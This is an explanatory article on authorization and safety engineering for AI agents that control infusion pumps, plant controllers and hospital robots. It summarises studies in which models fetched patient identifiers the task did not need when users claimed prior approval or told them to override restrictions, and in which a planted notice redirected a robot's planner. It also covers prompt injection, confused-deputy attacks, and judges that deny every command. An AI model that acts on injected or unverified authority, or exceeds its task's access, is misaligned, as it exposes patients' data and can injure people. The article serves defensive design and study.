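# Safety engineering for authorization failures in AI agents that control physical systems

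## Agents, permissions and physical control

An AI agent is software in which a model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. A person can read a chatbot's text and ignore it, but an agent's output also includes requests that other software executes, such as database queries, file edits and payments. Some of those requests now reach equipment. A hospital's record system can send an infusion rate to a pump, and a plant's supervisory software can open a valve, so an agent with access to either system can control equipment with the same kind of request it would use to look up a phone number.

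Authorization is the decision about whether a given identity may perform a given action on a given resource. Computer security developed the idea mostly for data, such as who may read a file or alter a record. Engineers who design pumps, reactors and presses work in a separate tradition, safety engineering, which starts from how equipment can injure people and how to prevent it. An agent that controls equipment falls under both fields, which have different vocabularies.

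### From a tool call to an actuator

The model inside an agent controls a pump or valve indirectly. It produces a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, a host program runs the request, and the result goes back to the model. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats this tool call as the point where a system should decide whether the agent may act, because a broad credential granted at the start of a task doesn't establish whether a particular call should be allowed. Many agents find and call their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface between models and outside software. Surapani and colleagues cite a count of 177,436 agent tools created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, a growing share of which act on the world outside the model.

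Hospitals had already linked electronic drug orders to infusion pumps before agents arrived. A physician enters an order in the electronic medical record, a pharmacist verifies it, and the pharmacy dispenses the drug to the ward. Slides from the University of Maryland School of Nursing (2016) follow an order for 450 mg of the antibiotic vancomycin every six hours through these steps to the pump and back into the record. Under the procedure introduced at UNMC, a university hospital in Nebraska, the nurse scans the patient's wristband, the medication and the pump at the bedside, then presses start. The record system has already filled in the values that the nurse once typed by hand, including the rate, the dose and the patient's weight. According to *Clinical and financial effects of smart pump-electronic medical record interoperability* (2018), this link also forces the use of dose-error reduction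 software, which compares the values with limits stored in the pump's drug library.

That software cannot compare the pump's settings with the order when the two are not linked. PSQH's *Smart Pumps, BCMA, and EMRs* gives examples of errors the software cannot catch, such as a nurse selecting dobutamine when the physician ordered dopamine, or programming heparin in units per hour when the order was in units per kilogram per hour. If the nurse enters the same number as in the heparin order, a 70 kg patient gets one-seventieth of the intended dose.

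Now suppose the hospital gives an agent a tool that amends infusion orders, and a physician asks the agent to lower a patient's sedative rate. The agent calls the tool with the patient's identifier, the order number and the new rate. The tool presents a credential to the record system, which checks the credential and writes the amended order. The pharmacist verifies the order, the nurse scans and presses start, and the pump's motor slows. The pharmacist and the nurse still review the new rate before the pump changes speed, but it reaches them through the usual channel under a physician's name.

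In an industrial plant, an agent's command can reach the equipment without passing through a person. Industrial control is part of operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitors or controls physical processes. Suppose an operator asks an agent to raise the level in a tank. The agent calls a tool that writes a new setpoint, or target value, to the supervisory software. That software checks the tool's credential, accepts the value and passes it to a programmable logic controller (PLC), the industrial computer that reads sensors and drives valves, motors and other actuators. The PLC repeatedly compares the measured level with the setpoint and holds the inlet valve open until the two match. In this example, the supervisory software makes the last identity check, and the PLC receives only the setpoint, with no record of who asked for it or why.

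### The Purdue levels

Engineers commonly sort the systems on such a route using the Purdue model, a hierarchy that runs from the devices touching the process up to the company's office network. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, uses the model to show where AI typically appears.

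| Level | What sits there | AI uses that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Source of data for training models |
| 1 | PLCs and remote terminal units | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing or keeping a known safe state |
| 2 | Supervisory control (SCADA) systems, distributed control systems, operator screens | Early detection of equipment faults |
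| 3 | Site-wide systems, such as manufacturing execution systems and historians, which store process data | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Enterprise and business networks | Workflow optimisation, including by language models and agents; analysis of OT and office data together |

Predictive machine-learning models belong mostly to levels 0 to 3. CISA places large language models at levels 4 and 5, potentially working on data exported from the OT network, and its table mentions agents only at those levels. The table describes typical practice, and the same document advises owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop. The table shows where a program runs, but not what the program's credential can reach. For example, an agent on the business network with write access to a level 2 system can move a level 0 valve.

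### Credentials and delegated authority

An identity is the name under which a system knows a person, a program or a device. Authentication establishes that a request comes from that identity, and authorization then governs what the identity may do. Surapani and colleagues note that an agent may hold a valid token and still lack authority for a specific request. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) distinguishes the tools an agent can invoke, which are listed in its menu, from what the agent is authorized to do. It also separates a task grant, by which a user gives an agent part of their own authority under stated conditions, from an approval, by which a person explicitly confirms one sensitive operation or widens the grant.

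Handing over part of one's authority in this way is delegation. In software it usually takes the form of a token, a small signed record that the agent presents with each request. MCP uses a standard called OAuth as its main way of authorizing agents, as Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, explain in a draft for the US standards institute NIST. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, set out the format that this invented token follows:

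```json
{
  "sub": "dr-lee",
  "act": { "sub": "infusion-agent" },
  "aud": "order-system",
  "scope": "infusion-order.amend",
  "exp": 1791374400
}
```

The "sub" field identifies the user whose authority the agent is using, and "act" identifies the agent. The "aud" field identifies the service that should accept the token, and "scope" gives the permitted action. The "exp" field gives the expiry time, here noon UTC on 7 October 2026, in seconds since the start of 1970. The order system should reject the token after then, even if the task is unfinished.

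If the issuer leaves out the "act" field, the token still works, but the receiving service cannot distinguish the agent from Dr Lee. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, reports that services often log an agent's calls as if the user had made them, so an investigator cannot tell who did what. Naming both the user and the agent solves this problem, but practice is still unsettled. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, argues that existing specifications define the "act" field but provide no consistent way to represent delegated actors across different kinds of token.

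The example also shows that a scope can specify no more than a kind of action. The token doesn't identify the patient, the drug or the rate, so the order system must settle those by its own rules or leave them open. For agents that run physical systems, South wants the delegated authority to be a machine-readable policy with limits, such as a range for a reservoir's level and a pressure that the agent must never exceed.

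Least privilege means that an identity should hold only the permissions its task requires. This is hard to apply to an agent because it may be able to do the same task in several ways that need different permissions. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an assistant preparing a report can process the records locally or send them to a hosted service, and only the second plan needs permission to disclose data. Booth and colleagues asked the public how to establish least privilege when an agent's actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE) has since published a summary of the replies, and its *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* page lists the project as still soliciting comments.

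### How authorization goes wrong

An authorization system can allow an action that it should have refused (a wrongful permission) or block an action that was needed (a wrongful refusal). Designers can reduce wrongful permissions by narrowing what the agent may do, but this increases wrongful refusals, and widening what it may do has the opposite effect. Most of the causes below can produce both kinds of error.

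Inherited broad rights are perhaps the most common cause. A deployer who cannot predict which permissions an agent will need has a reason to give it the user's full rights, or those of an existing service account. The token format can also make permissions too broad. Jones and colleagues point out that a request for several scopes at several services covers every combination of scope and service. For example, an agent may need to read orders in the record system and adjust rates on the pump server. If it requests both scopes at both services in one token, it also requests permission to read from the pump server and to adjust orders in the record system, although nobody chose to include either.

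An agent can also keep permissions it should no longer have. A physician may withdraw an approval while the action it covered waits in a queue, or an employee may change jobs while the agent keeps the old access. Expiry times limit the damage, but they are less effective when agents delegate. Jones and colleagues state that when an agent exchanges one token for another, the exchange creates no tight link between the two, and the protocol does not in general pass on a revocation. South calls revocation down a chain of agents largely unsolved and suggests capping the number of operations a credential allows, to limit the harm from a late revocation. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes "orphaned instances", which are delegates that keep running after someone has shut down the agent supervising them. It concludes that a permission change during a task must interrupt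 the agents, because a check at the start cannot detect it. Expiry times can also block legitimate work, since a long task can outlive its token and the system then refuses a step that everyone intended.

The user, the agent and the action can all be correct while the target is wrong. This can happen when two patients share a surname, or when two pumps have swapped rooms since someone last updated the inventory. If the policy covers every patient on the ward, the token passes the check and the change reaches the wrong patient. If the policy covers only one patient, a mistaken record can block a change meant for that patient. Bedside barcode scanning exists largely to catch these mix-ups, but an agent that works from a list of identifiers cannot scan a patient's wristband.

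Prompt injection is a cause of authorization failure that older software mostly lacked. A language model takes in its instructions and the material it reads as one stream of text, so a sentence in a retrieved document can steer it as an instruction would. This violates Zhou and Zhang's rule that information may inform an agent's decision without gaining any power to authorize an action. For example, an agent may learn from a maintenance log that a valve sticks, but it still needs authorization from elsewhere to open the valve. Surapani and colleagues class injection as a bypass of authorization, in which content from the bottom of the chain is treated as if it had the authority of the human at the top. Injection is dangerous when the agent's credential is already broad enough to permit the injected request.

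The confused deputy is a much older problem in which a privileged program acts for someone who lacks permission for the action. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines it using *R*, the set of pairs of identity and resource that the policy allows. A confused deputy occurs when (user, target) is not in *R*, (agent, target) is in *R*, and the agent carries out the request with its own permission. In the paper's example, an employee who may not open the personnel database asks an agent to show all salaries, and the agent, which has access, opens it. In a waterworks, a visiting contractor could similarly change a chlorine dose by asking the maintenance agent. The problem also occurs between agents, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* considers those built on language models particularly susceptible because developers do not generally train models to question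 the authority behind a prompt.

Surapani and colleagues treat injection as a variant of the confused deputy. This is fair in that both involve borrowed authority, but they call for different checks. Comparing the contractor's own rights with the request would catch the contractor, but it would miss injected text that steers an agent working for a fully entitled physician, because the expected user and agent are involved, the scope covers the action and the token has not expired.

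### Hazards, interlocks and safety functions

CISA reserves "safety" for physical safety and uses "security" for the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. On the safety side, a hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a syringe of morphine in a pump. A hazardous situation is the exposure of people, property or the environment to a hazard, as when the pump is connected to a patient and running too fast. Harm is the resulting injury or damage, such as the patient ceasing to breathe. The morphine was a hazard before anyone deployed an agent, but a wrongful permission can turn a hazard that staff had under control into a hazardous situation.

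An interlock is a rule enforced in equipment that prevents an action while a stated condition is unmet. A press with a guard interlock will not close while the guard is open, whether the command comes from the plant manager or an intruder. A safety function brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a specified hazard arises. For example, a trip shuts off the feed to a vessel when the pressure passes a limit. Engineers specify how reliable a safety function must be by assigning it a safety integrity level. A safe state is a condition of the equipment or treatment in which the risk is acceptable, and it depends on the process. The safe state for the press is standstill, while for an infusion maintaining a patient's blood pressure it is continued flow at the right rate.

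## From disclosed data to physical injury

An agent that wrongly reads a patient's record breaches confidentiality as soon as the data arrives. If it wrongly raises the patient's infusion rate, injury occurs only if the patient stays attached while the pump runs at the new rate for long enough, and staff may notice before then. A safeguard that acts after the command can therefore prevent the injury but not the disclosure.

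### Silent access to patient records

*Accessed, never disclosed* (Lee, Banerjee and Lee, 2026) measured how often medical agents fetch identifying details that their task does not require. The researchers gave five language models three tools. One returned identifiers, including names, dates of birth and social security numbers, and the other two returned clinical facts and laboratory results without identifiers. The records described 100 synthetic patients, and every identifier was a canary, an invented value that the researchers could search for later. Five of the nine tasks, such as staging kidney disease or checking for drug interactions, needed no identifiers, while the other four, such as looking up an insurance number, required them.

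In each trial, the model first chose which tools to call, then wrote an answer from the results. Lee and colleagues counted a trial as silent access when the model called the identifier tool for a task that did not need it and no canary appeared in the answer. They tested four boundary levels in the system prompt. The loosest pushed the model to gather everything, the next set no limit, the third told it to avoid identifiers unless strictly necessary, and the strictest was a formal policy based on the "minimum necessary" rule in US health-privacy law. They also worded each request in up to seven ways, which they call attack frames. One was a plain request, and the others added pressure or a pretext, such as urgency or a claim of prior approval. Including extra rewordings for three of the models, they ran 374,000 trials.

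Excluding trials with the prompt that pushed for everything, DeepSeek V4 Pro called the identifier tool needlessly in 24.4% of trials, Qwen3.6-Plus in 18.8% and GPT-OSS-120b in 10.5%. Their silent access rates were 10.4%, 9.8% and 5.5%. Claude Opus 4.8 made no needless calls at any prompt level. GPT-5.5 made them in about 0.5% of trials when the prompt set no limit, and in none under the two stricter prompts. The ranking is tentative because the researchers tested the last two models with only one set of wordings and reasoning settings differed between models.

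The formal policy cut needless calls by the other three models to between 1.3% and 6.7% of trials. In 48% to 93% of the remaining calls, the answer contained no identifier. This silent access persisted only when the user told the model to override its restrictions or claimed that someone had approved every call. Across the three levels that did not involve pushing for everything, the claim of approval alone produced needless calls in 43% to 76% of trials, compared with 0.3% to 1.3% for a plain request. The models treated a statement in the conversation as authorization, and the experimental tools answered every request, so nothing outside the model could block a call.

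Lee and colleagues then tested a check, placed between DeepSeek V4 Pro and the identifier tool, that determined whether the task needed identifiers. It cut silent access from 3.7% of trials to almost none. This is a best case, because the researchers gave the check the same rule they had used to sort the tasks.

None of these figures measures injury or lawbreaking. The minimum-necessary rule exempts treatment, and hospitals apply it by job role, so judging each tool call separately is stricter than the law requires. The study shows that an auditor who reads only an agent's answers will miss much of its access to records. To find that access, the auditor needs a log of tool calls, and Lee and colleagues recommend recording the task and purpose with each call.

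### How the harms differ

The worst physical outcome is death, whereas disclosing a record more often causes its subject to lose privacy, money or a job. The two ranges of harm overlap, however. ISO 14971, the international risk-management standard for medical devices, also counts damage to property or the environment as harm. *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971* (van Vroonhoven, 2022) lists loss of data and unauthorized access to data as examples of damage, alongside chemical leaks. Another of its examples is a lost X-ray image, which the hospital has to retake, giving the patient a second dose of radiation.

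Disclosed or altered data can also lead to injury when people act on it. If an agent reveals the new address of a patient who has fled a violent partner, the partner may go there. If an agent deletes a penicillin allergy from a record, the next doctor may prescribe penicillin. An identity check will not block that prescription, because the doctor is entitled to write it. The injury may come months after the deletion. The hospital can restore the entry from a backup, but this protects the patient only if somebody notices the deletion before the patient receives the drug.

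Disclosure is hard to reverse. A hospital can cancel a stolen password, but it cannot make a diagnosis secret again after a stranger has copied it. It can only limit the consequences by revoking access, warning patients and watching for fraud. The effects of a physical command can also be hard to reverse, even when an operator can restore the old setpoint in a second. Restoring an infusion rate does not remove the excess morphine from the patient's blood. Staff can give an antidote, but if the patient has gone without oxygen for too long, the brain damage is permanent.

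A single error can affect far more people by exposing data than by causing physical injury. One query can copy every record in a hospital, whereas one pump can injure only the patient attached to it. A plant, however, may hold enough fuel or toxic gas to injure people in the surrounding streets, and the number of injuries depends partly on who is there. According to Primatech's *Changes in the second edition of IEC 61511*, a guide to the main functional-safety standard for the process industries, whether a hazardous event causes harm depends on who is exposed and whether they can escape.

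Physical effects are often easier to detect than a silent read of data. When pressure rises or a patient's breathing slows, an instrument can raise an alarm while there is still time to act. This requires that the instrument works and that a person or an automated system responds.

### The ISO 14971 risk model

ISO 14971 treats an accident as a chain. A hazard leads, through a sequence of events, to a hazardous situation, which may or may not lead to harm. Risk is the combination of the probability of that harm and its severity. In van Vroonhoven's account, an analyst can split the probability of harm into two factors:

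*P* = *P*1 × *P*2

*P*1 is the probability that the hazardous situation occurs, and *P*2 is the probability that the situation, once it exists, leads to harm.

In the morphine pump example, an agent with authority over the whole ward selects the wrong patient's order and raises the rate, the pharmacist and nurse miss the mistake, and the pump starts. The authorization error is one event in the sequence that puts the patient in a hazardous situation. Narrower permissions and better checks reduce *P*1. A breathing monitor that brings a nurse to the bedside in time reduces *P*2, even though it leaves the wrongful permission in place.

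One hazard can lead to several hazardous situations, and each situation can cause harms of different severity. Van Vroonhoven advises assessing these as separate risks. An analyst who looks only at the worst outcome may miss a less severe harm that carries a greater risk because it happens more often. Manufacturers usually leave sabotage out of this analysis because they cannot foresee it, but van Vroonhoven notes that they can reasonably foresee breaches by hackers.

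The split into *P*1 and *P*2 is optional, and some practitioners reject it. In the forum thread *Probability of Occurrence* (Bills and O'Leary, 2023), O'Leary calls the concept "pedagogical and not practical" and points out that it comes from an annex that sets no requirements. This criticism is a fair warning against treating the product of *P*1 and *P*2 as a measurement, but the split still helps show where a safeguard acts.

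### An illustrative calculation

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 pump-rate changes a day across a hospital group, and 1 in 10,000 is unauthorized. That gives 0.1 a day, or 36.5 a year. Suppose other checks, such as the pharmacist's review and the pump's dose limits, stop 90% of them. The remaining 3.65 a year reach a patient, and the example counts each as a hazardous situation. If 1 in 20 of these causes serious harm, the expected number of patients seriously harmed is 3.65 × 0.05, or about 0.18 a year, roughly one every five and a half years.

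In the model's terms, *P*1 is 1 in 100,000 for each change and *P*2 is 1 in 20. Multiplying *P*1 by *P*2 and by the 365,000 changes in a year gives the same 0.18.

Suppose instead that the agent makes 36.5 wrongful record reads a year. If the harm is the disclosure itself, *P*2 is 1, because each wrongful read is a disclosure. A check before the read can reduce the number of disclosures, but a pharmacist or a bedside monitor cannot. Any later harm, such as fraud or an attack by someone who learns an address, has its own chain of events and probabilities.

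The pump result changes in proportion to each assumption:

| Assumption changed | Hazardous situations a year | Serious harms a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.65 | 0.18 |
| Other checks stop 99% | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| Other checks stop 50% | 18.25 | 0.91 |
| 1 in 1,000 changes is unauthorized | 36.5 | 1.8 |
| 1 in 5 hazardous situations causes serious harm | 3.65 | 0.73 |

The 90% figure is the most doubtful because it holds only if the checks catch an agent's errors as often as they catch people's. A dose limit stops only rates outside its range, and a pharmacist may trust an order that arrives under a physician's name. If most of the agent's errors are plausible rates for the wrong patient, the checks may stop far fewer than 90%. Van Vroonhoven also discourages estimating a device's risk without a safeguard that is always part of its design, so a manufacturer whose pump always enforces dose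 limits should include them in its initial risk estimate.

The calculation also assumes that errors occur one at a time and at a steady rate, which is often untrue of software faults. If an administrator installs a faulty policy that makes all 1,000 changes on one day wrong, and the other figures hold, 100 of those changes reach patients and five patients suffer serious harm that day. An attacker can do more harm by choosing the drug and the timing, which makes an average *P*2 meaningless. ISO's guidance to the standard (2020) has separate headings for random faults, systematic faults, security vulnerabilities, and risks whose probability nobody can estimate. An agent's authorization errors may belong under any of these.

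Finally, *P*2 here is an average over all the drugs on the wards. A brief excess of saline may cause no harm, while the same proportional excess of a drug that controls blood pressure can be dangerous within minutes. A hospital would need a separate estimate for each group of drugs. It would also have to add the harm caused when the system wrongly refuses a needed change.

### Process safety time

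In process engineering, process safety time is the interval between a failure in the process or its control system and the hazardous event that will follow if the safety function does not act. *Process Safety Time*, a definition from EEMUA, an association of industrial equipment users, adds that the safety system should be able to respond quickly enough in the worst case.

Much of this interval may be unusable. Ed Marszal, who heads the safety consultancy Kenexis and sits on the IEC 61511 committee, gives the example of a reactor whose cooling pump fails. The interval starts when the pump fails, but coolant keeps flowing for a while. The reactor then warms through its normal operating range, and the heat takes time to reach the temperature sensor inside its protective sleeve. Minutes may pass before the reading crosses the trip point and activates the safety function. Marszal uses the term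 "maximum equipment response time" for the time left between then and when the vessel ruptures.

He explained in January 2025 that the committee planned to replace process safety time with this term in the standard's response-time requirement. The collection of IEC 61511 documents that IEC (2026) issued in February still contained the 2016 edition of the requirements. Analog Devices' *The Importance of Time* quotes a definition from IEC 61508, the general functional-safety standard, that already moves the end of the interval to when protective action must be complete. In a vessel that keeps heating after its feed stops, that moment comes well before the rupture.

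Kenexis typically specifies ten seconds for a whole safety function, with one second for the sensor, one for the logic and eight for the valve. The valve gets the largest share because valves close at roughly an inch per second. A 30-inch valve may need 30 seconds, and engineers must then confirm that the process allows that much time.

The time available to prevent an accident can start with an agent's wrongful command, or with a wrongful refusal that blocks a command the process needed. Suppose an agent with excessive rights reduces the coolant flow to Marszal's reactor. The control system accepts the command, the log records it correctly, and the reactor begins to warm. By the time an analyst reviews the log the next morning and finds the cause, the vessel has already burst.

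Even a long process safety time may not be enough when nobody is watching for the failure. On the night of 10 December 2005, a tank at the Buncefield fuel depot in England was filling with petrol. According to the official account, the Competent Authority's *Buncefield*, the level display froze at 03:05 while the tank kept filling. The gauge's three alarms relied on the same reading, so none sounded, and a separate switch that should have shut the inlet valves did not work. By 05:37 petrol was spilling from vents in the roof. It formed a vapour cloud about 360 metres across, which exploded almost immediately after someone pressed the fire alarm at 06:01. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed nobody, perhaps partly because the neighbouring industrial estate was quiet early on a Sunday.

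The staff had about two and a half hours between the frozen reading and the spill. A level that stayed flat during a delivery was a sign of trouble, but the control room worked by responding to alarms. The Buncefield accident is an example of false data leading to injury while evidence of the fault was on a screen, though no agent or authorization error was involved.

After a privacy breach, investigators can still do most of the useful work with a log. They can find out whose records the agent read, close the access and tell the patients. An injury calls for the same investigation, and South wants an agent's identity bound firmly to its physical actions so that investigators can establish what it did. But South argues that for an agent running something like a city's water network, authorization also becomes part of the safety case, the structured, evidence-backed argument that a system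 is acceptably safe for a stated use. A log can support that argument only if something reads it and acts within the process safety time. South also wants the agent to refer high-consequence decisions outside its limits to a human operator. If the process is already heading towards an accident, waiting for the operator's answer uses up part of the process safety time.

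## Why a permitted command can still be unsafe

An agent's command can pass every identity check and still injure someone. Whether an action is safe depends on the current condition of the equipment or the patient, which can change within seconds while the agent's permissions stay the same. A command is admissible if it breaks no safety constraint in the present state. A command can therefore be only permitted, only admissible, both, or neither.

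| | Clinical example | Industrial example |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted and admissible | An agent with authority over a patient's pump requests 1 mg of morphine while the patient is breathing normally | An agent with authority over a machine sets its speed to 100 RPM while nobody is near the moving parts |
| Permitted but inadmissible | The same agent requests the same dose after the patient's oxygen level has fallen too low | The same agent sets the same speed while an operator is reaching into the machine |
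| Admissible but not permitted | An agent assigned to one patient slows another patient's saline drip, within the safe range for that patient | An agent assigned to the filling line starts the mixer in a half-full tank |
| Neither permitted nor admissible | An agent with no authority over the pump requests morphine for a patient whose oxygen level has fallen too low | A contractor's agent with read-only rights opens the inlet valve of a tank that is 96% full |

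An authorization system can work correctly and still let an agent give its own patient morphine at the wrong moment. The agent has current rights and has chosen the right patient and pump. Removing its authority over the pump would prevent the dose, but would also stop the agent from giving morphine when the patient needs it. To block only the harmful dose, the hospital also has to check the patient's condition. That check cannot replace authorization, because on its own it would let any agent adjust any drip on the ward as long as each change was medically safe.

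An agent may correctly diagnose a blocked filter yet recommend an unsafe response, such as opening a bypass line while a fitter is working on it. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for evaluating the advice that language models give to plant operators. Each recommended action must pass a series of gates, including evidence, authority, procedure and physical adequacy, before the evaluator ranks it by usefulness. A high score at one gate cannot offset a failure at another. Misra and colleagues have tried the method on only two plant descriptions, both from their own project, and do not claim that it is ready for use in a plant.

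### What a judge can tell from the command alone

A light curtain is a set of light beams in front of a machine's moving parts. If a hand breaks a beam, the machine must stop. *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model* (Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman, 2026), a study from Singapore Management University, describes a hypothetical operator who types "set machine speed to 100 RPM" into a chat interface for a PLC. The same command should be allowed if the curtain is clear and the other safety conditions hold, but denied if something has interrupted the curtain.

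Taukoor and colleagues cite a system in which a language model already changes values on a spray-coating machine. Its architecture has no safety check between the model and the controller, although its designers note that they could add one.

The study states the problem formally. Let *c* be a command, *s* a state of the machine and σ(*c*, *s*) the correct verdict, either allow or deny. Safety is text-identifiable over a set of states *S* if, for every command *c* and every two states *s*₁ and *s*₂ in *S*,

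σ(*c*, *s*₁) = σ(*c*, *s*₂)

In words, the command's text determines the verdict whatever the machine is doing. This is true of only some commands. A speed above the machine's permitted range is wrong in every state, so a judge who knows the range needs only the text. In the light curtain example, the judge must also know what the machine is doing.

If safety is not text-identifiable, no judge that sees only the text can be right every time. There must be a command *c* that has opposite correct verdicts in two states, *s*₁ and *s*₂. A judge that follows a fixed rule receives the same text in both states and gives the same answer, so it is wrong in one of them. A judge that guesses does no better on average. If it gives the correct verdict for *s*₁ with probability *q*, it gives the correct verdict for *s*₂ with probability 1 − *q*, so the expected number of correct answers is *q* + (1 − *q*)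 = 1 out of 2.

The proof holds regardless of the judge's intelligence, whether the judge is a small model, a much larger one or an experienced engineer who receives the command by text message. It also holds for an ordinary authorization check. The agent's identity, the requested action and the target machine are the same whether the curtain is clear or interrupted, so a rule that uses only those facts must return the same result in both cases.

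### The 15-pair experiment

A model given the machine's state can judge a command correctly, but it may still fail to use that state. Taukoor and colleagues tested this with 15 pairs of cases, in which the command stayed the same but the two states required opposite verdicts. In twelve pairs, the states differed in a single value. For example, the rules allowed an operator to open a tank's inlet valve when the tank was 50% full but not at 96%, and allowed a heater to switch on at 40°C but not at 92°C.

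The pairs came from a filling station, a mixing tank and a safety door. The researchers copied the filling station's rules from a real controller program and wrote the other rules themselves. They gave four language models the command alone, then the command with the safety rules, then the command with both the rules and the machine's state. Each model judged each case five times, and the researchers scored its most frequent answer. A model got credit for a pair only if it judged both cases correctly.

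| Model | Command only | With rules | With rules and state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 1 of 15 | 1 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0 of 15 | 0 of 15 | 13 of 15 |

Without the state, no model could reliably tell the two cases in a pair apart. The two prompts in each pair were then identical, so the three successes in the first two columns came from random variation across the model's five answers. Three models improved when given the state. Llama 3.1 8B did not, because it denied 94% of cases regardless of the values.

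Ordinary accuracy figures would have hidden this. Of the 50 cases in the full test, 33 were unsafe. Given only the command, Mistral Small 24B denied everything and scored 66%, while Mistral 7B allowed everything and scored 34%. Neither could tell a safe case from an unsafe one, and the larger model scored higher only because most cases were unsafe. Denying everything would also stop the plant from working.

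To check that the models were responding to the state, the researchers swapped the values within each pair, which reversed the correct verdicts. Mistral Small 24B then got 14 of the 15 pairs right, Qwen 11, Mistral 7B four and Llama one. The models' answers followed the values, but this doesn't show whether the models reasoned about them or matched patterns. A simple program that applied the rules directly got all 15 pairs right, as it had to, because the same rules defined the correct answers. Even so, engineers have little reason to ask a language model to apply a rule they can write down exactly.

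General-purpose content filters performed poorly on commands whose safety depended on an interlock. Llama-Guard 3 flagged none of the 28 such commands. Granite Guardian 3 flagged 12, but it also flagged 26 of 49 commands that the researchers had labelled harmless. Neither filter received the system's state, so their flags could not reflect the actual danger. Mistral 7B, also given only the text, denied none of ten commands that claimed an approval without evidence. As with the medical agents that Lee and colleagues tested, the text can show that someone claims approval but not whether the claim is true.

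The scores come from four small models with published weights, the largest with 24 billion parameters, on tests that the researchers mostly built themselves. Stronger models may well do better when they have the state. The state values were also complete, current and clearly labelled, which made the task easier than it would be in most plants. Nobody ran the commands on real or simulated equipment, so the study measured the models' verdicts but not whether accidents would follow. The proof, which is the more important result, doesn't depend on any of these choices.

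### The patient's condition

Patient-controlled analgesia is a clinical counterpart to the light curtain. The patient presses a button, and a pump delivers a small dose of an opioid. A lockout interval limits how often the pump responds. In *A preliminary assessment of vital-signs-integrated patient-assisted intravenous opioid analgesia*, the pump delivers 1 mg of morphine on demand and monitors the patient's oxygen saturation and pulse. It pauses when either measurement crosses a safety threshold and uses a longer lockout interval when it restarts. The patient has permission to press the button throughout, but whether a dose is admissible depends on the measurements.

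A patient's state is harder to describe than a machine's, and an opioid dose that is safe for one patient may be unsafe for another, or for the same patient on the evening of an operation. *Patient-Controlled Analgesia in ICU*, a scoping review, reports that the risk of the opioid depressing breathing rises with age, obesity, untreated sleep apnoea, and kidney or liver impairment, which changes how the body processes the drug. The risk is highest in the first 24 hours after surgery because some of the anaesthetic is still acting.

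To judge whether a dose is safe, an agent would need to combine facts that change slowly, such as kidney function, with measurements that can change in a minute. No single reading separates a safe dose from an unsafe one as clearly as an interrupted beam signals a hazard. A fixed threshold for oxygen saturation is still useful, but it covers only part of what a clinician would consider.

### A safe action outside the mission

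A physical safety check can miss an action that nobody authorized. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a hospital robot that an operator has authorized to carry medicine from the pharmacy to Nurse Station 101. A notice in the building acts as a prompt injection. The language model that plans the robot's route reads it as a change of orders and redirects the robot to Station 103. The new route involves no collision or excess speed, so a physical safety check accepts it.

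AuthGuard-R places two gates between the planner and the robot's controller. The authorization gate compares each proposed action with a mission the operator has confirmed and digitally signed. The mission specifies the robot, the permitted actions, the objects, the areas, any numerical limits and an expiry time, and it can set conditions on the robot's state. Before the comparison, software converts the planner's output into a standard form and labels the source of each value. A destination from the camera cannot replace the one the operator signed. If Station 101 really has closed, the operator can sign a new mission for Station 103.

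The safety gate separately checks whether the action is physically safe in the robot's current state. The controller acts only if both gates accept:

Execute(*s*, *a*, *t*) = *G*A(*s*, *a*, *t*) ∧ *G*S(*s*, *a*)

Here *s* is the state, *a* is the action, *t* is the time, *G*A and *G*S are the decisions of the authorization gate and the safety gate, and ∧ means "and".

Chepuri and Srivastava first wrote 11 unauthorized actions that were physically safe under their rules, along with seven legitimate ones. The safety gate alone allowed all 11 unauthorized actions. Both gates together blocked all 11 and still allowed the seven legitimate actions. Because the researchers chose unauthorized actions that the safety gate would accept, the test demonstrates the gap but doesn't measure how often it occurs.

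The researchers then tested whether real models would propose such actions. Over 240 trials, they exposed two planners, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B, to untrusted content that contradicted the mission. The planners proposed unauthorized actions in 109 trials, with Claude doing so in 23 of its 120 and Qwen in 86 of its 120. The authorization gate rejected all 109. Without the gate, a deployer would have had to rely on the model's own resistance, which differed greatly between the two planners.

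The gate enforces only what the mission contains. In an early run, it accepted an unwanted return to base because the mission omitted the condition that the battery must be low. It rejected the same action after the researchers added that condition. The gate also relies on correct position data. If the positioning system reports Room 101 while the robot is in Room 103, the gate can approve an action in the wrong room. The researchers have not yet run the system in a full simulator or on a robot.

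"Safe" also has a narrow meaning in this example because the safety gate checks only the robot's movement. The robot reaches Station 103 without hitting anyone, but the patient at Station 101 may miss a dose, and a nurse at Station 103 may give the medicine to somebody else. A safety check that covered the whole course of treatment might have rejected the delivery. Admissibility depends on the constraints engineers have written down, so an unauthorized action that passes the safety gate may be harmless or may exploit a gap left by a constraint they forgot.

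### When the recorded state is wrong

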